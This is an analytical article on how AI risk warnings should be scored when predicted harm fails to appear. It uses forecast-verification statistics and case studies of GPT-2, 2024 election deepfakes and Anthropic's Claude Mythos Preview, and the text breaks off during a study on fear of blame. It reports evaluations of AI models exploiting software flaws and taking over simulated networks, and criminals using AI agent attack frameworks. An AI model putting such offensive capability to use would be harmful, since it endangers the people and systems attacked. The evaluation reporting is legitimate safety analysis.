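# How AI risk warnings are judged when the predicted harm never arrives

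## What counts as a false alarm?

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not then occur in the stated place and time. Most of the exact vocabulary for false alarms comes from meteorology, where forecasters were checking tornado predictions against the record in the 1880s. Researchers, companies and officials now warn that AI systems may help someone spread a disease, break into a power grid or cause other large-scale damage. Often no visible harm follows, and critics call those who gave the warning alarmist. The critics are sometimes right, but a year without visible harm can follow either a careless warning or one that led people to prevent the harm. Judging a warning therefore requires knowing exactly what it claimed and how rare the event was to begin with.

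### Warnings and predictions

A warning differs from a prediction in that it is a statement that a harm may happen, not that it will, and its purpose is to make someone act before it does. Someone giving a warning need not claim that the harm is likely. For example, a lifeguard who calls swimmers in because of a dark shape in the water may think the shape is probably seaweed.

The wording alone often does not settle whether a speaker is making a forecast or a plea. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "illocutionary force" for what a speaker is doing with a sentence, as distinct from what the sentence means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates it with "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Similarly, "Criminals will use this model against hospitals" may be a forecast that its author is willing to have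 marked right or wrong, or a plea to repair hospital software, made by someone who hopes the sentence will turn out untrue.

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote about the dangers of technology, argued that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" and that it would be deeply unjust to mock the alarmists later because things did not turn out so badly (quoted in *technology philosophy and faith*, Claremont Review of Books). That is a fair defence of a warning that people heeded, but a much weaker one of a warning that everyone ignored and that still came to nothing. Without some limit, it would put every prophet of doom beyond criticism. A warning includes the factual claim that the harm is likely enough to be worth acting on, and that claim can be wrong.

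### Capability and harm

Many AI warnings are about what a model can do, such as "This model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software." "Criminals will use it to shut down a hospital network by December" is a claim about harm, with an actor, a result and a date. When people confuse the two, the lack of an attack by December seems to refute both claims, though it refutes only the second.

The absence of harm does not by itself show that a warning about a model's dangerous capabilities was wrong. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous abilities, defines a dangerous capability by how far the model can advance someone along a path to misuse. Whether harm occurs also depends on where the model is deployed, what the user intends and whether a filter catches the output. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the significance of a dangerous-capability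 test depends on whether the ability carries over to the environments, tools and permissions of a real attack. For example, a model that breaks into a practice network may fail against a defended one.

A tester can be confident that a model has a dangerous ability and still not expect it to cause harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tester is 90% sure the model has the ability. If it does, the tester thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a criminal gets past the safeguards this year, and then a one-in-four chance that the attack brings a hospital down. Multiplying the three gives a 4.5% chance of such an outage this year, so the tester expects the year to pass without one.

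The way to check a capability warning is to test the capability again under more realistic conditions. If the capability does not appear in those tests, the warning was a false alarm, regardless of what criminals did.

AI developers tend to base their formal alarms on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the developer's thresholds are capabilities that "significantly increase" existing risks of such harm or present a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat. The framework doesn't attach probabilities to these thresholds, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes its stated risk tolerances as vague. A critic who points out that thousands of people have not died is therefore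 rebutting a forecast the developer never made. For the same reason, nobody can credit the developer with having judged the risk correctly.

### The two-by-two table

Once a warning names an event, a place and a time, its result is easy to classify. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, uses the standard names for the four possible results: a hit (a warning and the event), a miss (the event without a warning), a false alarm (a warning without the event) and a correct negative (neither).

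If an event happens in 10 of 1,000 weeks, its base rate, meaning how often it happens whether or not anyone warns of it, is 1%. A sensitive warning system, which goes off on slight evidence, might catch 9 of the 10 events and give 91 false alarms. A strict system, which goes off only on strong evidence, might catch 6 and give 14 false alarms.

| | Event occurs (10 periods) | No event (990 periods) |
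|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hits: sensitive 9, strict 6 | False alarms: sensitive 91, strict 14 |
| No warning | Misses: sensitive 1, strict 4 | Correct negatives: sensitive 899, strict 976 |

Three measures come out of this table, each with a different denominator.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Sensitive | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate: the share of events that had a warning | hits ÷ all events | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
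| False-alarm ratio: the share of warnings with no event after them | false alarms ÷ all warnings | 91/100 = 91% | 14/20 = 70% |
| False-alarm rate: the share of uneventful periods that had a warning | false alarms ÷ all uneventful periods | 91/990 ≈ 9% | 14/990 ≈ 1.4% |

The false-alarm ratio and the false-alarm rate sound alike, but for the sensitive system they differ by a factor of ten. Specialists also confuse them. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) is a correction that a group of weather researchers published after using the wrong term in their own work. They examined 26 articles that used the terms in American Meteorological Society journals and found that 10 departed from the accepted definitions. A reader who sees that a warning system has "a 91% false-alarm rate" needs to know what the 91% is a share of.

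Someone who hears only the warnings experiences the ratio. Nine times out of ten the sensitive system goes off and nothing comes. Yet it stays silent through 91% of the uneventful weeks and misses a single event in 1,000 weeks, which is a respectable performance. The ratio is high because there are 99 uneventful weeks for every eventful one, so even a small rate of error among them produces more warnings than the real events can. In symbols, if b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

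false-alarm ratio = F(1 − b) ÷ [F(1 − b) + Db].

False alarms outnumber hits whenever F(1 − b) is larger than Db. With 9 hits in the example, the system would have to give fewer than 9 false alarms in 990 uneventful weeks for most of its warnings to be correct. A system that gave no warning in 99% of those weeks would still fall just short, with about ten false alarms to nine hits.

The false-alarm ratio can be lower when the event is common, as with rain. The Joint Working Group's made-up example has a year of daily forecasts with 105 rainy days, 82 hits and 38 false alarms. The false-alarm rate is 15%, worse than that of either system above, but the false-alarm ratio is only 32% because rain is common. If the event in the earlier worked example were ten times rarer, occurring in one week in 1,000, the sensitive system's ratio would rise to 99% with no change in its skill. Tornadoes are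 closer to this case than rain is, because they are rare in any one place. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, reports that 74% of American tornado warnings over five years were false alarms.

For rare events, how often a system was right is the worst of these measures. In the worked example, the sensitive system is right in 908 weeks of 1,000 and the strict one in 982, but a system that never warned would be right in 990. In 1884 a forecaster named Finley reported 96.6% accuracy in predicting tornadoes. As the Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts* recounts, colleagues soon pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. A commentator who dismisses every warning of an AI catastrophe can build up a good record in the same way until a catastrophe happens.

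The table also doesn't show which system is better. Going from the strict system to the sensitive one catches three more events but adds 77 false alarms, about 26 for each extra event caught. That may be tolerable if each alarm leads to a fire drill, but it may be ruinous if each leads to the evacuation of a city. The Joint Working Group accepts that deliberately overforecasting a rare event can be justified when a miss would have serious consequences, and gives fog at airports as an example.

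AI warnings fit the table badly because there are few of them and the base rate of the worst events is unknown. A short run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that a warning system is faulty. If each warning from the sensitive system has a 91% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that five in a row are false is 0.91⁵, or 62%. For the strict system it is 17%. An observer who stopped trusting either system after five false alarms could easily be rejecting one that was working as designed.

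### What "nothing happened" can mean

Suppose a laboratory warns in January that criminals may use its new model to shut down a hospital network before the end of the year. The year ends with no known hospital shutdowns. At least seven explanations are possible.

- The warning was mistaken. The model could not do what the laboratory thought, or the laboratory badly misjudged the odds.
- It was an honest low-probability warning. The laboratory put the chance at 5%, and 5% was correct. Nineteen such warnings in twenty end in a quiet December, so one outcome says almost nothing about whether the figure was right. Scoring probabilities takes many forecasts and a method of its own.
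- Someone averted the harm. Hospitals repaired their software, or the laboratory closed the accounts of the people who were trying. Successful prevention removes the evidence that prevention was needed, which is known as the preparedness paradox.
- The harm is late. The attack comes in March. The laboratory got the date wrong, but a hospital that acted on the warning in January was right to do so.
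- It nearly happened. The attackers got in, and a fault in their own code stopped them.
- It happened unseen. A hospital recorded the attack as an ordinary breakdown, or nobody traced it to the model.
- The warning was too vague to test. If the laboratory had spoken only of "serious misuse" in "the near future", no December could have counted against it, and none could have counted in its favour.

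A scorekeeper using only the two-by-two table would record nearly all of these as false alarms. That would be wrong for the unseen attack, which was a hit. The vague warning doesn't fit in any cell. Only the mistaken warning comes close to what people mean by "alarmist", and even then it matters whether the laboratory could have known better in January.

Weather researchers have given the near miss the most attention. Barnes and colleagues argued in 2007 that scoring each warning as a success or failure denies forecasters proper credit, and that a tornado warning that misses by two minutes should be judged differently from one that misses by two hours. They proposed a scale that classes an event as unwarned, under-warned, perfectly warned, over-warned or falsely warned, depending on the size of the error in intensity, location and timing.

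In official tornado statistics, the label "false alarm" covers very different days. Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson examined 13,593 false alarms from 2000 to 2004 in *Tornado False Alarms on Days with No Reported Tornadoes*. Only 31.6% fell on days when the local forecast office confirmed no tornado anywhere in its area. On 18 February 2000, the Nashville office issued 40 tornado warnings in about four hours, and the storm reports for central and eastern Tennessee listed no tornadoes, high winds or large hail. On 15 September 2004, as Hurricane Ivan came ashore, the Tallahassee office issued 70 warnings that also count as false alarms, but 18 tornadoes touched down in its area that day. It would be odd to call the Tallahassee forecasters alarmist. Some of the false alarms in the data were probably correct warnings, because weak or short-lived tornadoes in sparsely populated areas often go unconfirmed.

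The scale is harder to apply to AI than to tornadoes, whose distance from a town can be measured in miles or minutes. There is no comparable measure of how close an attack came to succeeding. Someone defending a poor record also has an incentive to describe an ordinary incident as a narrow escape. A near miss is more convincing evidence if the warner said beforehand what would count as one.

### The shepherd boy

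People whose warnings come to nothing are often accused of crying wolf. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy amuses himself by shouting that a wolf is attacking the sheep, and the villagers run to help but find no wolf. He does this more than once. When a wolf really comes, he shouts again and nobody helps. The "cry-wolf effect", named after the villagers' behaviour, is when people trust warnings less, or respond to them less, because of earlier false alarms.

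The boy who cried wolf was lying, because he knew there was no wolf. Most people now accused of crying wolf believed what they said, and a forecaster with a 91% false-alarm ratio will produce the same run of false alarms in good faith. But a person who privately puts the danger at 5% and announces it as a certainty has misled the public, even if the fear is sincere. To show that, a critic needs evidence of what the person believed at the time, not just evidence that the harm never arrived.

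The public is divided on whether a false alarm implies fault. Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone, shortly after tornadoes or tornado warnings in their counties, and asked them to describe a false alarm. The largest group, 41.1%, described a reasonable warning that did not come true ("weathermen aren't perfect"). Another 35.2% described a warning without just cause. Some of them meant honest mistakes, such as a spotter misreading a cloud, but others spoke of false information, and one answered "they lied to us". Another 2.3% said there are no false alarms with tornadoes. Only about 11% of the sampled numbers led to an interview, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65, so these percentages are rough. Still, most of those who gave a broadly correct definition brought up blame or responsibility without being asked.

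## What followed three well-known AI warnings?

In February 2019 OpenAI held back a language model because it feared that people would misuse it. Before the 2024 elections, researchers and international bodies warned that AI-made fakes could mislead voters. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model that could find and exploit flaws in software. Critics have called each warning exaggerated. OpenAI and Anthropic gave neither a probability nor a date for the harm they feared. The election warnings had a deadline because the voting dates were known.

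### GPT-2

OpenAI, then a relatively obscure research company, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the program on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue coherently for a page or more, but it could also drift off topic, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Getting a good passage usually took a few tries.

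OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It said people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could build a copy, but thought withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

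The words "too dangerous to release" do not appear in that announcement, although The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes them to OpenAI in quotation marks. OpenAI claimed that the risk of misuse justified a delay, and nine months without incident are only weak evidence against that. The paraphrase is much easier to refute, because OpenAI released the model nine months later without incident.

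As a precaution, OpenAI released the model in stages. It published four sizes, measured in parameters, which are the values adjusted during training.

| 2019 | Size published | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
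| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse on websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that some users there discussed misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI found nobody writing the code to do it. Those who discussed it showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch.

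This kind of monitoring can easily miss skilled groups working for a state, which do not usually plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Their finding is therefore mostly about amateurs and moderately skilled programmers. They concluded that the threat from such people was less immediate than they had thought, in effect admitting that the original warning was at least early.

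The warning was more accurate about what GPT-2 could do. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge news articles, some written by GPT-2 and some from the *New York Times*. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. A person had preselected some of the samples to imitate a disinformation campaign. At the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, researchers trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a November post, OpenAI described their results, announced the release of the full model, and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

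On the day it released the full model, OpenAI reported the lack of misuse, so its finding could not cover what people did with that model afterwards. For most of the nine months, the public had only smaller versions. Still, the delay probably did not prevent much, because other groups were building similar models. Nvidia trained a model more than five times as large, and a group at Brown University published its own version of GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who worked on the Brown version, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best available tools for detecting text they had generated.

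By August 2019, AI researchers were already divided over OpenAI's decision, which some considered a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

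The alarm looked stranger by 2024, when a person could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). In *Import AI 375* (2024), Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time of the announcement, recalled "wild-eyed technologists" who had used the model to make "some very confident claims". That is harsher than the 2019 text deserves, given the doubts OpenAI expressed in it. In a passage that Willison quotes, Clark argues that well-founded forecasts of AI harm will come true at some point, but that the forecasters have a poor record on when, on what scale and how severely. He considered this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. The admission is candid, but a forecast that something will happen "at some point" can never be proved wrong.

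GPT-2 is now a standard comparison when a company withholds a model. The Decoder compared Anthropic's Mythos to it in April 2026, and the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus did the same two months later. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that several people who wrote the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, including Clark, had since moved to Anthropic, and he accused them of repeating a publicity routine.

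GPT-2 is a weaker example of a false alarm than its reputation suggests. OpenAI set no date by which the harm should have appeared, and later tests supported its claims about the model's abilities. The critics have a stronger case about urgency, because OpenAI looked for nine months and found no instances of the misuses it had listed.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Sarah Kreps, one of the Cornell researchers who tested GPT-2's news articles, was among the scholars who later warned that AI-generated text could erode democracy. By 2024 much of the concern was about deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, recordings or videos of things people never said or did.

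Some of the warnings were very broad. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and added that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". It is hard to say what result in any particular election could have refuted this. WBHM's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* describes a more specific fear, a "nightmare situation" in which a bombshell image, video or recording came out just before the vote, on election day or the day after. This version can be checked because it includes an event and a date.

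A real incident came almost at once, in January 2024, when thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. In Taiwan's election the same month, a China-based operation used deepfake videos to promote a made-up "secret history" of the outgoing leader, Tsai Ing-wen. Microsoft called the operation the first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. Carr and Köhler (2024) note in *AI-pocalypse Now?* that people quickly uncovered both deceptions and began debunking them.

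Governments also took precautions. Days after the New Hampshire calls, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. Poynter (2024) counted sixteen American states that passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, many requiring a disclaimer on synthetic media published close to a vote. The federal Election Assistance Commission gave election administrators tips for dealing with AI.

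After the elections, several groups tried to count the fakes.

- The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation, looked at all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It found 215 cases of deepfake electoral disinformation, or about four per country. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* describes this as much lower than expected.
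- Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reviewed cases that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from around the world. In 39 of the 78, the reviewers found no intent to deceive.
- Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, gathered 231 deepfakes from social media between May and December 2024, all related to the American presidential election.

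The last figure shows how much these counts depend on the method. One team found more deepfakes around a single election than another found in 50 countries, presumably because the teams searched in different places and counted different things. None of the totals includes fakes that nobody recognised, and fakes that fool people are the hardest to recognise.

Even a complete count would not measure the effect on votes. To measure that, a researcher would need to know how many people saw each fake, how many believed it, and how many of those then voted differently or stayed at home. Most verdicts on 2024 are therefore informed judgements. Diálogo Político (2025) concluded that in most of the elections AI-generated content was largely absent, reached relatively few people and did not sway the outcome, so the warnings were "overblown or at least premature". Carr and Köhler judged that AI disinformation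 was rarer and less influential than widely expected. The warnings were about destabilised societies and upended elections, and effects that large would have been difficult to miss, although nobody could rule out that a fake moved a few hundred votes somewhere.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers one explanation for the shortfall. It sorts political uses of AI by whether they are obvious or hidden, and by whether they promote or attack someone. The warnings were mainly about hidden attacks, but the influencers, political consultants and other creators in the study mostly made their use of AI obvious or promotional to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Carr and Köhler found something similar in Pakistan, Indonesia and India, where AI use was more common and included audio and video messages from the candidates themselves.

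A later campaign could contain many times more AI material without proving the 2024 warnings right. A party that uses AI to make a cheap advertisement under its own name isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. Evidence for the original warning would have to show that AI material misled enough voters that it could have affected the result.

The warning about an election-eve bombshell is the easiest of the three to judge. If the reviewers are right that no fake swung an election in 2024, it was a false alarm for that year. Writers at the Knight First Amendment Institute deserve some credit for predicting beforehand that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. The institute's longer review, *Don't Panic Yet*, suggests that alarmist talk about AI and elections could distract from other harms, lead to poor policy and reduce people's trust in democracy, which would be some of the damage that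 warnings about elections are meant to prevent.

### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), made one claim about capability and another about harm.

The capability claim was that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it, for example to crash a machine or take control of it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting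 to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread, possibly to people who had no commitment to using them safely. It said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It gave no probability and was loose about timing. It said that it would "not be long" before the capabilities spread, that models were likely to improve substantially within months, and that defending the world's software might take years.

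As a precaution, Anthropic restricted access to the model. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers did. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it intended to release models of similar ability once it had developed safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

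Anthropic could not describe the unrepaired flaws without helping attackers, so it published cryptographic hashes of the details. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It does not reveal the contents, but once the document comes out, anyone can confirm that it matches the code. This made the announcement's claim about capability unusually easy to check, though the hashes could not settle any other claim. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, regarded the hashes as a sign of confidence, since Anthropic's credibility would deservedly suffer if it could not back them up.

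### Tests and early verdicts

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

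The institute also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial equipment. The institute later reported that the version given to Glasswing partners had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

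These results supported the capability claim, but the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Marcus had made a similar objection the day after the announcement, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*. He argued that one of Anthropic's demonstrations had been easier than a real attack because the testers had switched off a protective barrier called a sandbox. He added that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. Marcus disputed the size and immediacy of the threat, but he accepted the demonstration as proof that governments and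 companies needed to get their "regulatory and technical house in order".

Some of the claims Marcus attacked came from commentators. Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, had worried about children accidentally blowing up the power grid. Wiblin had described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", but later called the line overstated and regretted it. Wiblin explained that only the best state hackers have shown they can break into iPhones remotely, and that a model that finds serious flaws in a system may still be unable to combine enough of them to get in. Anthropic had made neither claim, but people who remember April 2026 mainly through the headlines may be judging the company by them.

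Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. A week later it released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, and put a version with added safeguards on general sale. Marcus responded that "the world has not ended" and that Mythos was suddenly no longer too dangerous to release.

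Marcus was right that no visible catastrophe had occurred, but Anthropic had not predicted one within two months. The release was also consistent with what Anthropic had said in April, that it would release such models once it had safeguards. Marcus's point about the speed is stronger, because if two months of work on safeguards could make such a model safe to sell, the danger was easier to manage than many people had understood in April. Wiblin conceded something similar, writing that broad access with very strict safeguards would probably have been fine from the start.

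Wiblin thought the lack of visible disasters was weak evidence about Mythos. The safeguards might be working, most break-ins might still be undetected, or criminals might be slow to change their habits. Mythos might also be far ahead of anything attackers could get, in which case the lack of disasters would be a sign that Anthropic had been right about its model.

### Epoch AI's review

Two days after the June release, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. One of the sceptics' main arguments was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many security tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one the partners received. Others used tests so easy for both models that they could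 not show a difference.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can develop exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. In Anthropic's own comparison, which involved several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

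The index also gives a rough date for Anthropic's "not be long". On the earlier trend, a score like Mythos Preview's was due around November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. This is a forecast of test scores, and attackers might get such a model later, or might never get one without safeguards. Still, it suggests that someone judging the warning in June should not have expected the feared spread to have happened yet.

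Epoch AI was much less certain that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding vulnerabilities. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending.

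Two examples show how hard it is to separate the model's contribution from the effort people put into finding flaws. Firefox's developers fixed 25 security flaws in January and 423 in April. By Wiblin's rough estimate, they were already fixing about 65 a month in February and March, with better tooling and Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview seems to account for much of the rise but not all of it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos found just one low-severity vulnerability in curl, along with four false positives, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

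Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were not just hype. It wrote that if they became widely available, defenders would probably have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. That condition was not met while Anthropic kept the model restricted or guarded, so a summer without such an increase could not refute the warning.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Official warnings became more urgent during the year. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both cyberattack and cyberdefence, adding, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by 22 September software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

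On 3 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual report. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Officials cited the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities as evidence that the change was under way, although experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The NCSC also considered it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. People will be able to score this forecast because it specifies a method, a target, a date and a probability, though only a verbal one. All of these are more precise than anything in Anthropic's warning about harm.

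Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. The attackers were using software frameworks in which AI agents carry out much of the work of a break-in. Security professionals had designed such frameworks to test their clients' defences. Attackers paired them with cheap open models, or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent framework, Artex, which was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

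The NCSC's two November statements seem to conflict. If attacks had been rising since September, they were already rising when the agency published its annual report. Reports from victims may have taken weeks to arrive and form a pattern. The statements may also have been about different things. Early in the month, officials were comparing exploitation with the surge in newly found vulnerabilities. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses used in the attacks reported on 24 November were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Martin's articles give no figures for the attacks, so an outsider can't tell how large the rise was.

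### Was the April warning right?

The autumn attacks broadly fit Anthropic's warning. The company had written that AI could make cyberattacks much more frequent and destructive, and by November AI-assisted attacks were more frequent, as well as cheaper and faster. The attackers were also the kind of users Anthropic had worried about.

But the attacks do not confirm Anthropic's more specific warning, which was about models that could discover unknown flaws and turn them into exploits better than almost any human. The autumn's attackers mostly used cheap models to exploit old flaws, and the NCSC wrote that their tools gave them "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. If anything, this supports Marcus's remark in April that open-weight models could already do a fair amount. The same attacks might well have happened if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

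The attacks do not refute the warning either. Anthropic set no deadline, and attackers had no known access to a model like Mythos without safeguards. In October the company widened access to versions with fewer restrictions, but only for security professionals who qualified. Its partners had also been repairing flaws for months, and it is hard to tell how much harm that prevented. Confirming the warning would require evidence that attackers were using AI on a large scale to find and exploit previously unknown flaws. If models at the level of Mythos were freely available without safeguards for a long period and serious attacks did not increase, that would be strong evidence against the warning.

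AI's cyber capabilities have continued to advance. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network that the AI Security Institute had built, even though its designers had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet. The result makes it harder to argue that the abilities reported in April were exaggerated or a one-off, but it comes from a test and does not show that attackers have done the same.

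### Why the month of the verdict mattered

Much of the disagreement about Mythos arose because people judged an undated warning at different times. Suppose Anthropic had instead issued one of the four dated warnings below on 7 April. The table shows how a scorekeeper would have marked each one in November, using only what the NCSC had made public by then.

| Invented warning | Score on 3 November | Score on 24 November |
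|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks will rise markedly by 7 July 2026 | False alarm | False alarm |
| AI-assisted attacks will rise markedly by 7 October 2026 | False alarm | Hit |
| AI-assisted attacks will rise markedly by 7 April 2027 | Too early to score | Hit |
| Attackers will use AI to exploit unknown flaws on a large scale by 7 October 2026 | False alarm | False alarm |

The October deadline for a rise in attacks had already passed on 3 November, so nothing that happened later in the month could affect whether the warning had come true. Yet the score changed from a false alarm to a hit, because the NCSC then reported that the rise had begun in September. Anyone scoring a warning about cyberattacks therefore needs to wait some time after the deadline for the evidence to come in.

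The verdict depends on the warning's wording as much as on the date. With the same October deadline, a warning about AI-assisted attacks in general counts as a hit, but one about unknown flaws is still a false alarm. Anthropic's actual warning was vague enough that a supporter could choose the first reading and a critic the second. Marcus gave his verdict in June, before any of the four deadlines had passed.

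## Are people blamed for warning of something that does not happen?

Anthropic could carry on much as before after Marcus mocked its warning, but a single researcher who suspects a danger has more to lose. Price (2022) points out in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that scientists who raise the possibility of a technological catastrophe may face disapproval both as doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. Such dangers tend to be new and rare, so scientists have little data and must speculate, and some may decide to keep quiet.

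There is better evidence that people fear this blame than that they receive it.

### Fear of blame

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans recruited online imagined being experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions. If the virus never emerged, the money would be wasted.

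The researchers told half the participants that their names would be public if they gave the warning, and the other half that they would remain anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about being blamed averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

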